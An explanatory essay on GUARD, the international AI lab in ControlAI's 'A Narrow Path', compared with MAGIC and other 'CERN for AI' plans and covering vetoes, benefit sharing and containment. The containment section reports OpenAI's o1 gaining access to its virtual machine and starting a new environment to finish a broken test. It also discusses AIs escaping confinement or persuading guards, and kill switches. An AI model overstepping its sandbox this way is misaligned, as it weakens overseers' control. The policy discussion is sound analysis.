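# GUARD: the international AI laboratory proposed in "A Narrow Path"

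## What is GUARD, and where did the idea come from?

GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, is a proposed international laboratory for advanced artificial intelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control over powerful AI, proposed it in October 2024 in *A Narrow Path*, its policy plan for preventing human extinction from AI. Countries would set up the lab under a treaty. Its researchers would do work too risky for private companies, under the kind of security that governments use for military secrets, and the lab would share the results that prove safe with the countries that signed the treaty.

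Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, described the lab in a podcast interview titled *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the interview on 25 October 2024.

The plan depends on distinguishing two kinds of very capable AI. Superintelligence is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and Miotti adds that it could in many cases be smarter than all humans combined. Transformative AI could automate much work and research but remains a tool under human control. Miotti's example is a stronger version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, that would cover most of chemistry and biology. Such a system could change medicine without acting on its own in the world.

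Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23, less than a hundredth as much, and still beat human experts at its one task. So compute is a fair guide to a system's general capability but a poor guide to its ability in a single field. Miotti calls it a very good but imperfect proxy.

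### The three phases of the plan

In Phase 0 (Safety), the first phase of ControlAI's plan, countries pass laws and build institutions that should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti admits that the 20-year figure is partly a way to make planners check, as they would check a proof, whether their measures together would last that long. It also allows for how slowly governments build institutions.

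The measures limit compute and ban specific dangerous kinds of AI development. Developers could not use AI systems to improve other AI systems, and they could not build AI that can break out of the environment it runs in. They would also have to show in advance what a system would be unable to do. Other AI development would continue, and Miotti expects it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

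Readers objected to the ban on AI improving AI. ControlAI limits the ban to "found systems", its term for AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. In the comments on *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong, ControlAI argued that this limit leaves most harmless software unaffected. A reader replied that the definition seems to cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today. Both points are correct, because found systems are a small share of the world's software but make up most of the AI that people are trying to improve.

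Phase 1, Stability, which includes GUARD, is meant to keep those measures in place once countries start to compete. A government will soon question restraining its own developers if other countries race ahead, so ControlAI wants international institutions that can survive rivalry between states and catch rogue projects.

Phase 2, Flourishing, is the development of transformative AI under human control. It starts with a science of intelligence, including a metrology (a science of measurement) that would let engineers predict what a system can do before they build it. Miotti compares the present with the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another but had no scale to measure temperature. Researchers might build a first scale by giving AI systems the same tasks as remote workers and recording exactly where the systems fail.

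### Two bodies, two jobs

The institutions of Phase 1 include a monitor, the International AI Safety Commission (IASC), and a laboratory, GUARD, which would do the research. ControlAI models the commission on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The commission would track stocks of compute and check that each country enforces the safety rules and licenses its own developers.

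Miotti wants both prohibitions and a joint lab because prohibitions alone wouldn't remove the pressure to compete. Some country would eventually press ahead alone, and might develop superintelligence by accident or on purpose. A joint lab would let countries pursue their AI ambitions together and give them something to gain by signing the treaty.

GUARD could hardly work without the commission, because without inspections a member state could run a secret project alongside the shared one. But the commission could in principle police a ban even if there were no lab.

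Miotti describes GUARD's aim as transformative AI. GUARD would not build superintelligence, and the case for Phase 0 allows no exception for an international lab, because it holds that everybody loses if anyone develops superintelligence before people know how to control it. Miotti concedes that nobody can yet say where the permitted kind of AI ends and the forbidden kind begins. If researchers knew where the line was, they could stop well short of it, as engineers do when they add a safety margin to a bridge. But GUARD belongs to Phase 1, and the science that might locate the line belongs to Phase 2, so the lab could be working towards a limit it cannot measure.

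### From MAGIC to GUARD

The idea behind GUARD appeared a year before *A Narrow Path*. In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be highly secure, put safety ahead of speed and distribute its benefits among member states. Those states would forbid everyone else to train a system using more than a set amount of compute. The suggested limit was 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments could be brought to agree to this, and offered MAGIC as one possible picture of a safe future.

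The companion paper, Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), also dates from October 2023, although the current copy carries a later date. It refers to the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit as still to come, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, credit the work to Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023. MAGIC has more power in this version. Besides doing research, it sets the compute limits, revises them as methods improve, and maintains a "kill switch" that governments could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use.

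GUARD keeps much of MAGIC, including the shared lab under a treaty, the tight security, the insistence on AI that is safe by design, and the promise of benefits for members. Miotti called both a "CERN for AI". The largest change is in enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues had left it to the signatory states, which would verify one another's compliance, and in *Taking control* Miotti gave it to the lab itself. The 2024 plan gives monitoring to the IASC. That looks like an improvement, since a lab that builds the most powerful AI should probably not also decide what everyone else may build. The ambition changed too, though less than one might expect from the names. MAGIC's researchers were to begin with narrow scientific tools and move on to general-purpose systems once they had shown that this was safe, with no stated ceiling. GUARD has a ceiling, at least for the 20 years of the ban. But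 the controllable, work-automating systems that Hausenloy and colleagues hoped for are very close to what ControlAI now calls transformative AI.

It is less clear how much of MAGIC's monopoly GUARD would keep. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be the only advanced AI facility in the world. Miotti made a weaker claim in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying that GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. But one LessWrong reader took the plan to include a ban on competitors.

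### What "CERN for AI" means

CERN is the European Organization for Nuclear Research, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, countries founded it in 1954 to pool expertise and resources that no one country could provide alone. Sastry and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Particle physics needs machines that no university can afford, and advanced AI needs enormous computing clusters, so governments could share the cost of a cluster and perhaps even of the factories that make the chips. They also point out that such projects have kept political rivals working together. CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and the fusion project ITER includes the United States, China and Russia.

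The CERN model appealed to Hausenloy and colleagues for reasons of control as well as cost. Only CERN has the Large Hadron Collider, so whoever runs CERN decides who uses it.

The comparison with CERN has limits. BlueDot Impact's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* warns that it can give people a false sense of knowing how to build an institution for AI. CERN's remit is fundamental research, and a measurement of the Higgs boson is harmless no matter who has it. But Miotti expects that bad actors could turn GUARD's results into weapons, and that the lab might have to release some results only to member governments.

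The label is also loose. Sastry and colleagues separate three projects that could go by the name:

- A CERN for frontier AI would train the most capable general models of the day, safely and for shared benefit.
- A CERN for "AI for good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research.
- A CERN for AI safety would study how to understand and control AI systems.

GUARD is mainly a frontier project, since it would build powerful AI that companies would not be allowed to build, though its promised results sound like public goods and its work would depend on safety research. A pure safety institute, by contrast, can study models that others have made. Lewis Ho and colleagues treated these options separately in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper that Hausenloy and colleagues cite. Their proposed safety project is modeled on CERN and would get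 access to AI systems through agreements with the leading developers. A separate "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop advanced AI and spread its benefits. Ho and colleagues doubted whether such a body could pursue technology powerful enough to matter internationally and still keep dangerous systems from spreading, a doubt that applies fully to GUARD.

ControlAI's plan pairs a lab with an inspectorate. Three months before it came out, Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposed a similar division, with one agency to monitor and verify and a "CERN for AI" to bring the training of frontier models into a single facility. Others use "CERN for AI" to mean something quite different. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European lab controlled by its member countries, at first those of the EU and the European Economic Area plus trusted partners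 such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. GUARD, by contrast, is part of a plan that needs the United States and China to agree. By mid-2026 the confusion over the term had, if anything, grown. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues for an IAEA-style body instead, and its author cites in a comment a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label.

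### Where the proposal stands

ControlAI's more recent appeals to governments focus on prohibition. In March 2025 the White House science office was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), ControlAI asked for a US regulator that would license large training runs and forbid superintelligence. It also wanted an international deal under which countries such as the UK, France and China would accept American safety standards, impose equivalent rules at home and help fund research and security. ControlAI did not mention a joint lab or specify who would do the research, but it presented *A Narrow Path* in the same document as its comprehensive policy proposal.

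Fifteen months later, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that an international prohibition was the only solution. Under this proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries based on "trust but verify". Members could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. In the article, Miotti neither calls for a joint lab nor rejects one.

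There is little reason to read much into the omission. The article is short and argues for one thing. The 2025 submission went to an administration whose declared policy was American dominance in AI, which made it a difficult audience for a shared laboratory. The ban is also compatible with GUARD, which was never supposed to build superintelligence. Miotti wrote in 2026 that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people, and the 2024 plan started from the same premise. ControlAI is now asking for the ban and the means of verifying it, which is closer to the commission's role in that plan than to the lab's.

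## What research would the lab do, and would it be safe?

GUARD would do AI research beyond the limits set for private companies. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti described this work as some of the riskiest AI development and potentially the most beneficial, and said the lab could be allowed to go further because of its tight security.

ControlAI's licensing scheme would limit companies by capability as well as compute. It includes a test in which AI systems do the same tasks as remote workers. A system that beat the workers would count as over the compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. GUARD's extra freedom therefore seems to start at roughly human-level general ability. Miotti calls this the danger territory, because an AI as competent as a person can also do AI research, and machines work much faster than people.

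Miotti's description of the lab includes no compute limit, no site and no rule for when the researchers must stop. It also leaves open whether the Phase 0 bans would bind GUARD, which matters most for the ban on using AI systems to improve other AI systems. Miotti defends that ban by arguing that self-improving AI could break through every other limit. That argument applies equally inside a secure lab, but researchers at the frontier would have the most to gain from an exception.

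### How MAGIC would have worked

Hausenloy and colleagues described MAGIC, the 2023 forerunner of GUARD, in much more detail. ControlAI may not have kept any of these details, but they show how such a lab could run.

MAGIC's researchers would begin with the largest models of the day, which in 2023 were at the level of GPT-4. They would first try to reproduce the same abilities in a safer form, whereas a company would normally train a bigger model next. The new models should be interpretable, meaning people can follow the computation inside them, and bounded, meaning people know the limits of what they can do. Once the researchers had a model that matched existing systems and was provably safe, they could slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

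Narrow systems are fairly easy to bound. Miotti's example is a neural network that detects cancer in medical images. Its developers trained it only on those images and gave it no means of running code, so they can be confident it won't hack a computer. For a general model, a developer might keep all chemistry out of the training data and then show that the model had not inferred any chemistry from the rest. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound a fully general system, but admits that nobody has done it.

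Hausenloy and colleagues mention two designs that might be safer. A "cognitive emulation" would mimic human-like processes so that its limits are predictable. The "Open Agency" model would separate a system's picture of the world from its planning and acting. They acknowledge that little evidence supports safer designs so far, and that these two could not compete with an ordinary black-box model (one whose workings people cannot follow) that had more compute.

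They call this handicap a "safety tax". A model becomes more capable and easier to sell if its developer connects it to the internet and gives it more compute, so unsafe systems tend to win in a competitive market. MAGIC could accept the handicap because it would have no competitors.

MAGIC's sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and patrols, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would work in separate compartments and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements under threat of prison, and could not do similar AI work after leaving. The site would have to be politically neutral. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise and strong relations with both the United States and China.

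"A Narrow Path" cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The example is weaker than it looks, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed its design to the Soviet Union during the war.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single lab. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, but more sites would be harder to secure and control.

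Isolation would make it harder for MAGIC to discover what its models can do, a problem the MAGIC proposal doesn't discuss. The proposal quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that developers have to release a model to a million people before they discover some of the things it can do. MAGIC would not have a million users, so its staff would have to find by deliberate testing what companies now find partly by accident. The plan to expand only after proving safety depends on their finding it.

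Some of the safety research could itself make AI more dangerous. One way to rely less on black-box models is to get the same ability out of a smaller one. If that technique got out, someone could apply it to the largest models and produce a far more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it with outside researchers, including those in signatory countries. But even with vetting, a method for getting more ability from less compute weakens any compute cap.

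### The objection to exempting one lab

*A Narrow Path* starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and an international lab would not know either. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list a joint global project, such as MAGIC, among the possible responses to AI risk. They accept only a halt, because they argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, which means making it reliably act on human values.

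A LessWrong reader turned this into a dilemma for MAGIC, in response to a draft treaty on compute caps that Miotti had worked on. If governments set the cap so low that exceeding it is certainly harmless, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If the cap is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is harmless, it isn't safe for MAGIC to exceed it either, because an AI could escape control no matter who built it. The reader also argued that, politically, people can accept a rule with no exceptions, but won't accept that something is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group.

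The dilemma leaves out training that is above the cap but probably harmless. Governments would deliberately set the cap below the dangerous level, because nobody knows exactly where that level is. Scher and colleagues do this with their limit of 10^24 FLOP. By their count, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that by mid-2025. MAGIC's first step, rebuilding GPT-4-level models, falls in this probably harmless range. The objection is much stronger against the next step, when the lab makes models more capable than any that exist and experience with older ones is no longer much of a guide.

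GUARD also has a defence that MAGIC lacked, because the ban on superintelligence would apply to the lab too. GUARD could work on AI above the companies' limit but below the one set by the ban, so nobody would have to claim that it can handle AI of any power. This would answer the reader's argument if someone could determine where the ban's limit lies, but nobody can yet.

### Can security make up for missing knowledge?

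In *The Narrow Path*, a blog post of questions and answers from a webinar on ControlAI's plan, David Wood (2024) argues against relying on the strict security used in some biomedical research to make AI experiments safe. Wood argues that supposedly secure biological labs have a long history of leaks, and that some AIs may be powerful enough to escape any confinement, physically or by manipulating people. Wood would rather forbid certain experiments until it is clear that they are safe, if that ever happens.

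In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the highest containment class, as a model for an international AI lab's operating rules and decision-making. They also consider how the lab would prevent leaks and respond if its work created a global security threat. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a Biosafety Level 4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a precedent for dividing scientists into groups that work independently.

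The precedent shows that governments will allow very dangerous research under containment. But AI is harder to contain on both of Wood's points. A thief who copies a model's files can make any number of further copies, and an AI, unlike a virus, might plan its own escape or persuade a guard to help.

Miotti gave an early example of the escape problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on a computer security challenge that turned out to be broken. The model gained high-level access to the virtual machine running the test, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, and people dispute whether this counts as breaking out, but it did get past one of the test's boundaries, and it did so only to finish the task.

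### A lab that can stop

A better reply to the objection is that MAGIC would have no legal rivals, so if it saw something alarming in a new model, it could stop for as long as it needed to. A company in the same position has a reason to carry on, because a rival may overtake it if it stops.

Having no competitors would probably lower the risk a good deal compared with the present situation, but it does not answer the objection, because stopping helps only if someone notices the danger in time. Miotti says that developers may still be discovering what a model can do a year after testing it. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a system could improve rapidly during training, so they want the lab to be able to abort a run at the first signs of dangerous capabilities. If those signs appear too late, the lab would not stop in time even without competitors.

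The lab might also lose its freedom to stop. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD could sell stock and subscriptions to win over the industry and raise the lab's productivity. It would then be under pressure from investors and customers waiting for the next model, and perhaps from governments that had joined for the benefits. It also isn't clear that GUARD would have MAGIC's full monopoly.

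What the lab could research, and how safely, depends largely on what "provably safe" means. If it requires something close to a mathematical proof, the researchers may never get beyond existing models, and the lab would in effect be a well-guarded safety institute. If a good record in tests is enough, they could move on to new models, but they would do so without the understanding that, according to the objection, is missing.

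### What other plans permit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft agreement would let anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, an amount of computation that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in about a week. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

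The agreement creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, neither of which is a joint AI lab. The technical body would lead some research on ways to monitor how people use chips. It could also make exceptions to the halt by authorising training above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, unless a council member vetoed this.

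But these exceptions are easier to defend against the LessWrong reader's objection because they depend on what is being trained, whereas GUARD's depends on who is training it. To justify a medical exception, a government has to argue that the system is harmless. GUARD's systems may not be, so the government has to argue that the builders can be trusted with them.

The draft would also restrict much of the research that a lab like GUARD would want to do, including new training methods that make general AI significantly more capable or sharply reduce the compute it needs. MAGIC's idea of getting the same ability from smaller black boxes would very likely be restricted. The technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which to ban. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think that a compute cap would fail without it. They cite an estimate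 that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, comes much closer to ControlAI's position. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests that countries could sort AI into four tiers:

- Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation.
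- Higher-risk AI would need a licence, under safety standards that countries share.
- Only an international joint lab could develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures were available.

The joint lab and the ban above it match GUARD and the ban on superintelligence almost exactly. Both plans share a weakness in that someone has to decide, before training starts, whether a system will be very risky or extremely risky. Scher and colleagues write that they would also prefer to regulate by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do, so they count FLOP instead.

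### Does a halt need an exit plan?

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence disagree about how the stop should end. Wood is prepared for a permanent ban. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040. ControlAI's 20-year stop, counted from 2024, would end in 2044. A set date helps governments plan, but nobody can promise that alignment research will be finished by then.

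Scher and colleagues propose conditions instead, and expect that meeting them could take decades. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology would also have to be in place. World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms open.

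There is a practical case for deciding early how to exit. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might not last long enough. Leaders could then have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of dropping the agreement and building it themselves. A government would then be better off with a shared lab that had years of experience than with a hurried national project. But the lab would also spend those years producing knowledge that a covert project could steal.

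Some researchers hope for a much shorter halt, in which early human-level AI does the alignment research. OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team aimed to use AI this way, and Anthropic still works toward that goal. GUARD would be an obvious place to try, since it could have human-level systems when companies could not. Scher and colleagues call the approach an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, stronger ones are more dangerous to build, and researchers may not be able to control either kind well enough to trust the work.

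Yet Scher and colleagues might accept a shared project later. They list a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution as one possible condition for lifting the halt, and they would want it alongside an alignment field that already had years of success. ControlAI would have GUARD operate while the ban was still in force, so its researchers might have to train models beyond existing ones before anyone had shown how to control them.

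## Why would countries join, and who would control the lab?

A country that signed the treaty would accept limits on its own AI development and inspection by the IASC. GUARD would do the research that the country's companies could not. Once the researchers had proven a result safe, the lab would release it to everyone or only to the governments that had signed.

Miotti wants the lab to reward countries for joining and to relieve the pressure to compete. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti mentions two rewards, help with hard scientific problems and the automation of some labour.

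Both aims assume that countries will trust the strongest members to share what the lab produces. Hausenloy and colleagues faced the same problem with MAGIC, which they thought the United States and China could champion with a few supporters. They wanted early, credible commitments that every other country could take part, and benefit sharing written into the lab's governance. They also argued that sharing a scientific discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. That is true of the recipe for a drug, but an AI system that automates office work needs chips and electricity wherever it runs, so a poor country could receive the system and still be unable to use much of it.

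"A Narrow Path" cites TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as its precedent for sharing, and credits it with giving developing countries access to medicines from richer ones. TRIPS is a discouraging example because it obliges most members to grant patents on medicines, and developing countries had to campaign until 2001 before the other members confirmed that they could override those patents to protect public health.

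The order of events is another difficulty. ControlAI puts the limits in Phase 0 and the lab in Phase 1, so a government would have to weigh an immediate loss against the future results of a lab that doesn't exist yet. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025) came out of an event at which participants looked for weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. A reviewer praised it for pointing out that countries lack incentives to join the treaty system as Phase 0 describes it.

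In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, sketches a "CERN for AI" that would release useful products and scientific results in its early stages, before the most ambitious work begins. GUARD could shorten the wait in the same way by releasing narrow systems, which are easier to prove safe.

### Who gives up the most?

The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked Miotti to consider the treaty from Nigeria's point of view. Nigeria's government might think its economy would grow faster if the country stayed out and used the most powerful models it could get. Miotti answered that Nigeria would also be in danger if countries failed to cooperate, and that the lab's benefits would be a further reason to join.

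Nigeria is probably one of the easier countries to persuade. None of its companies trains models anywhere near the proposed limits, so it would give up little by accepting them. If it stayed out, it might also lose access to advanced AI chips, because under the MAGIC proposal members would stop exporting them to countries that had not signed.

The United States and China would give up far more and have the least to gain from sharing. Miotti's earlier draft, *International treaty for global compute caps*, would have required every party to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. A commenter suspected that this line would make certain countries less likely to agree. The commenter didn't name them, but they are probably the countries with the most to share. GUARD's terms are a little easier for those countries, since only signatories would benefit.

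So the leading powers would need a different reason to join, and the best one is that their rivals would stop too. Miotti argues that if countries don't agree to prevent superintelligence together, one of them will have to force the others, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. Brundage adds that a joint project could gradually reduce the threat from an adversary's military AI and save some of the cost of matching it. These arguments work well on a government that already believes superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it, but a government that expects to control superintelligence would still want to win the race.

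Leading countries have occasionally shared control of a technology they could have kept to themselves. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the United States could have set up a communications satellite system alone in the 1960s. Instead, it gave up some control and created Intelsat with other countries because it wanted the good publicity of an international organisation. But a satellite telephone network was unlikely to decide the balance of power.

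### Would Nigeria receive the results?

If GUARD finds a fundamentally better way of doing something, people can often use it for harm as well as good. Docker then asked whether Nigeria would really get such a discovery.

Miotti conceded that misuse would remain a problem even after researchers had learned to control AI. The stronger AlphaFold he hopes for would have no aims of its own, but it could help a malicious user design pathogens that kill millions of people. Even results proven safe might therefore go only to member governments, through special channels.

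Requiring that a tool be "proven safe" doesn't quite settle what GUARD could release, because a tool that will never escape control can still be dangerous to hand out. If "proven safe" covers only loss of control, GUARD could release a system that helps people make pathogens. If it also covers misuse, many of the most valuable results in biology might never leave the lab.

Sending such results only to governments also conflicts with Miotti's argument for non-proliferation. Earlier in the same interview, he says that every additional country with a dangerous technology multiplies the ways it can go wrong. If most of the world signed the treaty, well over a hundred governments would receive results through the special channel. Some would have poor security, and a few might want the weapon. The lab would be under pressure to separate the members it trusts from those it doesn't, and Nigeria could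 end up among the untrusted members after accepting the same limits as everyone else.

Hausenloy and colleagues were more open about this. They proposed that many countries take part in MAGIC's moratorium but only a few in its most advanced research, and thought countries would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety.

"A Narrow Path" doesn't say who at GUARD would decide that a result is safe to share, or whether a country could appeal. This matters because a powerful member could call a result dangerous just to keep it from a competitor, and nobody could easily disprove the claim without seeing the result.

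In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models on security grounds, as Miotti recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Anthropic had to disable both models and restored them on 1 July. It had made those users no treaty promise, as GUARD would have, but the episode suggests how a leading government might behave if it thought one of GUARD's results was dangerous.

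The lab could give countries some access to a system without publishing it. Brundage would let them use the most capable AI remotely, perhaps up to a limit, and give them freer access to weaker versions. Some models could also run in secure data centres abroad. Remote access would suit Nigeria fairly well. Its scientists could ask for help with a malaria vaccine, and the lab could refuse requests that looked like weapons work. But the lab could cut Nigeria off at any time, so the country would depend on whoever ran it.

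### The Executive Board and its vetoes

"A Narrow Path" proposes an Executive Board modelled on the UN Security Council, according to a passage quoted in a webinar audience question that Wood published. Major member states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats, each with a veto over the board's decisions. A wider Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority.

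The quoted passage doesn't mention GUARD or the IASC, so it's unclear whether the board would run the lab, the monitor or both. The questioner reasonably took the passage to describe the governance of Phase 1 as a whole, which would put both bodies under the board.

If the board ran the IASC, a permanent member that broke the rules could veto any action against itself, much as Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally Syria over chemical weapons. If the board ran GUARD, a permanent member could block the release of a result, the admission of foreign scientists or the next large training run.

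The veto's effect on the lab would also depend on what happens when the board fails to agree. If GUARD needs the board's approval before it trains a more capable model, any permanent member could block the training, which would make the lab more cautious. But if GUARD may proceed unless the board orders it to stop, one member could keep a dangerous project running against the wishes of all the others. Scher and colleagues use the veto in the cautious way, since a member of their council can block exceptions to a halt that otherwise continues.

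*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the general case for such vetoes. It discusses chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use, with several states approving any change to those rules. If each state had a veto, AI development would need the consent of all the major powers, which could be justified when the consequences are global and possibly existential. The veto could apply only to chips for AI research, so that a dispute wouldn't shut down hospitals or other critical systems that already run on AI.

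However, Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its veto to slow the shared project while its own caught up.

### Would vetoes protect the strongest?

The webinar questioner objected that vetoes would make wide compliance impossible and economically marginalize countries without one. The permanent members could share GUARD's benefits among themselves, and the other countries could not stop them. The questioner cited the failure to control nuclear weapons in 1946 as a precedent.

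That year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, named after the American negotiator Bernard Baruch. As *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* describes it, the plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority with strict control over dangerous nuclear research, materials and facilities everywhere. National programmes could have built these facilities only under the authority's licence, and the plan would have spread them equitably around the world. Eleven states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, would have governed the authority, and none would have had a veto.

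The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented his country's counter-proposal. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. According to Guerreschi in *OpenAI's disbandment of its AI alignment team*, neither plan could get past the vetoes of all five permanent members. Guerreschi campaigns for a similar treaty on AI and would look for a way to negotiate it without those vetoes.

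The failure of the Baruch Plan supports the questioner less than it seems to. The veto stopped the authority from being created, and any treaty on GUARD would face the same obstacle even if GUARD's board had no vetoes, because nobody can make the United States or China sign. The Soviet Union also objected to the Baruch Plan partly because it would have taken the veto away. ControlAI could therefore cite 1946 in favour of GUARD's board, since the great powers may join only if they can block decisions they can't accept.

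Wood quotes a reply from Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of One World Trust and spoke at the webinar. Whitfield argues that Phase 0 is extremely urgent and that countries could reach an agreement much faster if it left vetoes in place. He proposes two treaties. The first would keep the vetoes and do just enough for Phase 0. The second would be a stronger agreement, in the style of the Baruch Plan, for long-term security.

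This reasoning about speed is sensible, but the second treaty would be hard to get. It would take a privilege away from the countries whose consent it needs, and by then they would be used to it. The permanent members of the Security Council still have their vetoes after eighty years, partly because they can block any change to the UN Charter. Countries could make the first treaty expire on a fixed date to force new talks, but if those talks failed, the limits on superintelligence would expire too.

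### Voting without vetoes

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists other ways that international organisations give powerful countries more influence, including votes weighted by some measure of size, permanent seats, and special majorities that a proposal must win within each of several blocs. It also explains that a higher voting threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but lowers the risk that a majority will exploit the states it outvotes.

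Weighted voting has the best record of attracting the countries that GUARD needs. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that ITER, whose members include the United States and China, uses it. The International Seabed Authority, which countries set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, does not use it and failed to get the United States to join. GUARD's members would have to agree on what to weight votes by. Weighting by compute would favour the United States, while weighting by population would favour India and China.

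States might also give up a veto if they could opt out safely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a country that rejected new rules could let its chips revert to an older, more restrictive set. It could keep using AI but would lose access to frontier research. Major states would probably not accept that loss indefinitely, so this option would suit Nigeria better than China.

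### Could the lab become too powerful?

Another member of Wood's audience worried that ControlAI's plan addresses the concentration of power too late, because one or two states or people might already rule the world by the end of the first two phases. Whitfield answered that work on Phase 1 could begin before Phase 0 was complete, and that governments could stand up to the big technology companies once they had secured a pause.

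Docker raised a similar objection in the Future of Life Institute interview, asking Miotti whether limits on what everyone may build amount to authoritarian control. Miotti replied that people already accept a ban on building nuclear weapons in the backyard. Limits now would also need less surveillance than limits later, because once dangerous AI has spread to every house, governments can find it only by watching them all.

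Both replies concern people outside the lab. A small group of staff inside it would have direct access to the most capable AI in the world, and the host country's police and army would be just outside. If someone used the system for their own purposes, a board in another city might find out too late to stop them.

Brundage would treat where the AI is located and who controls it as separate questions. CERN keeps its machines in one place, yet many countries decide how to use them. Brundage would ask governments and the public to help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and the level of risk the project may take. More parties would have to approve the most serious decisions, and people chosen at random could make some of them, since they would have no stake in a rival project. Everyone should know who can change the AI's goals, and staff should have protected ways to report a leader who lies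 about it.

These measures work only while the people in the lab obey the rules. A 2026 proposal would therefore give member states ways to stop the lab themselves. A central body would hold most of the world's advanced computing power, but a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the chips remotely. They could also vote for a pause against the body's wishes. As a last resort, a single state could attack the facilities, which would stand far from cities to limit deaths.

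The minority switch is a better safeguard than ControlAI's board, at least against recklessness, because one permanent member could no longer protect a dangerous project. It would also prevent any single country from stopping a safe project out of spite. The attacks are much harder to justify, since the host country might treat a missile strike as an act of war even if a treaty called it legitimate. Hackers could also target a remote switch.

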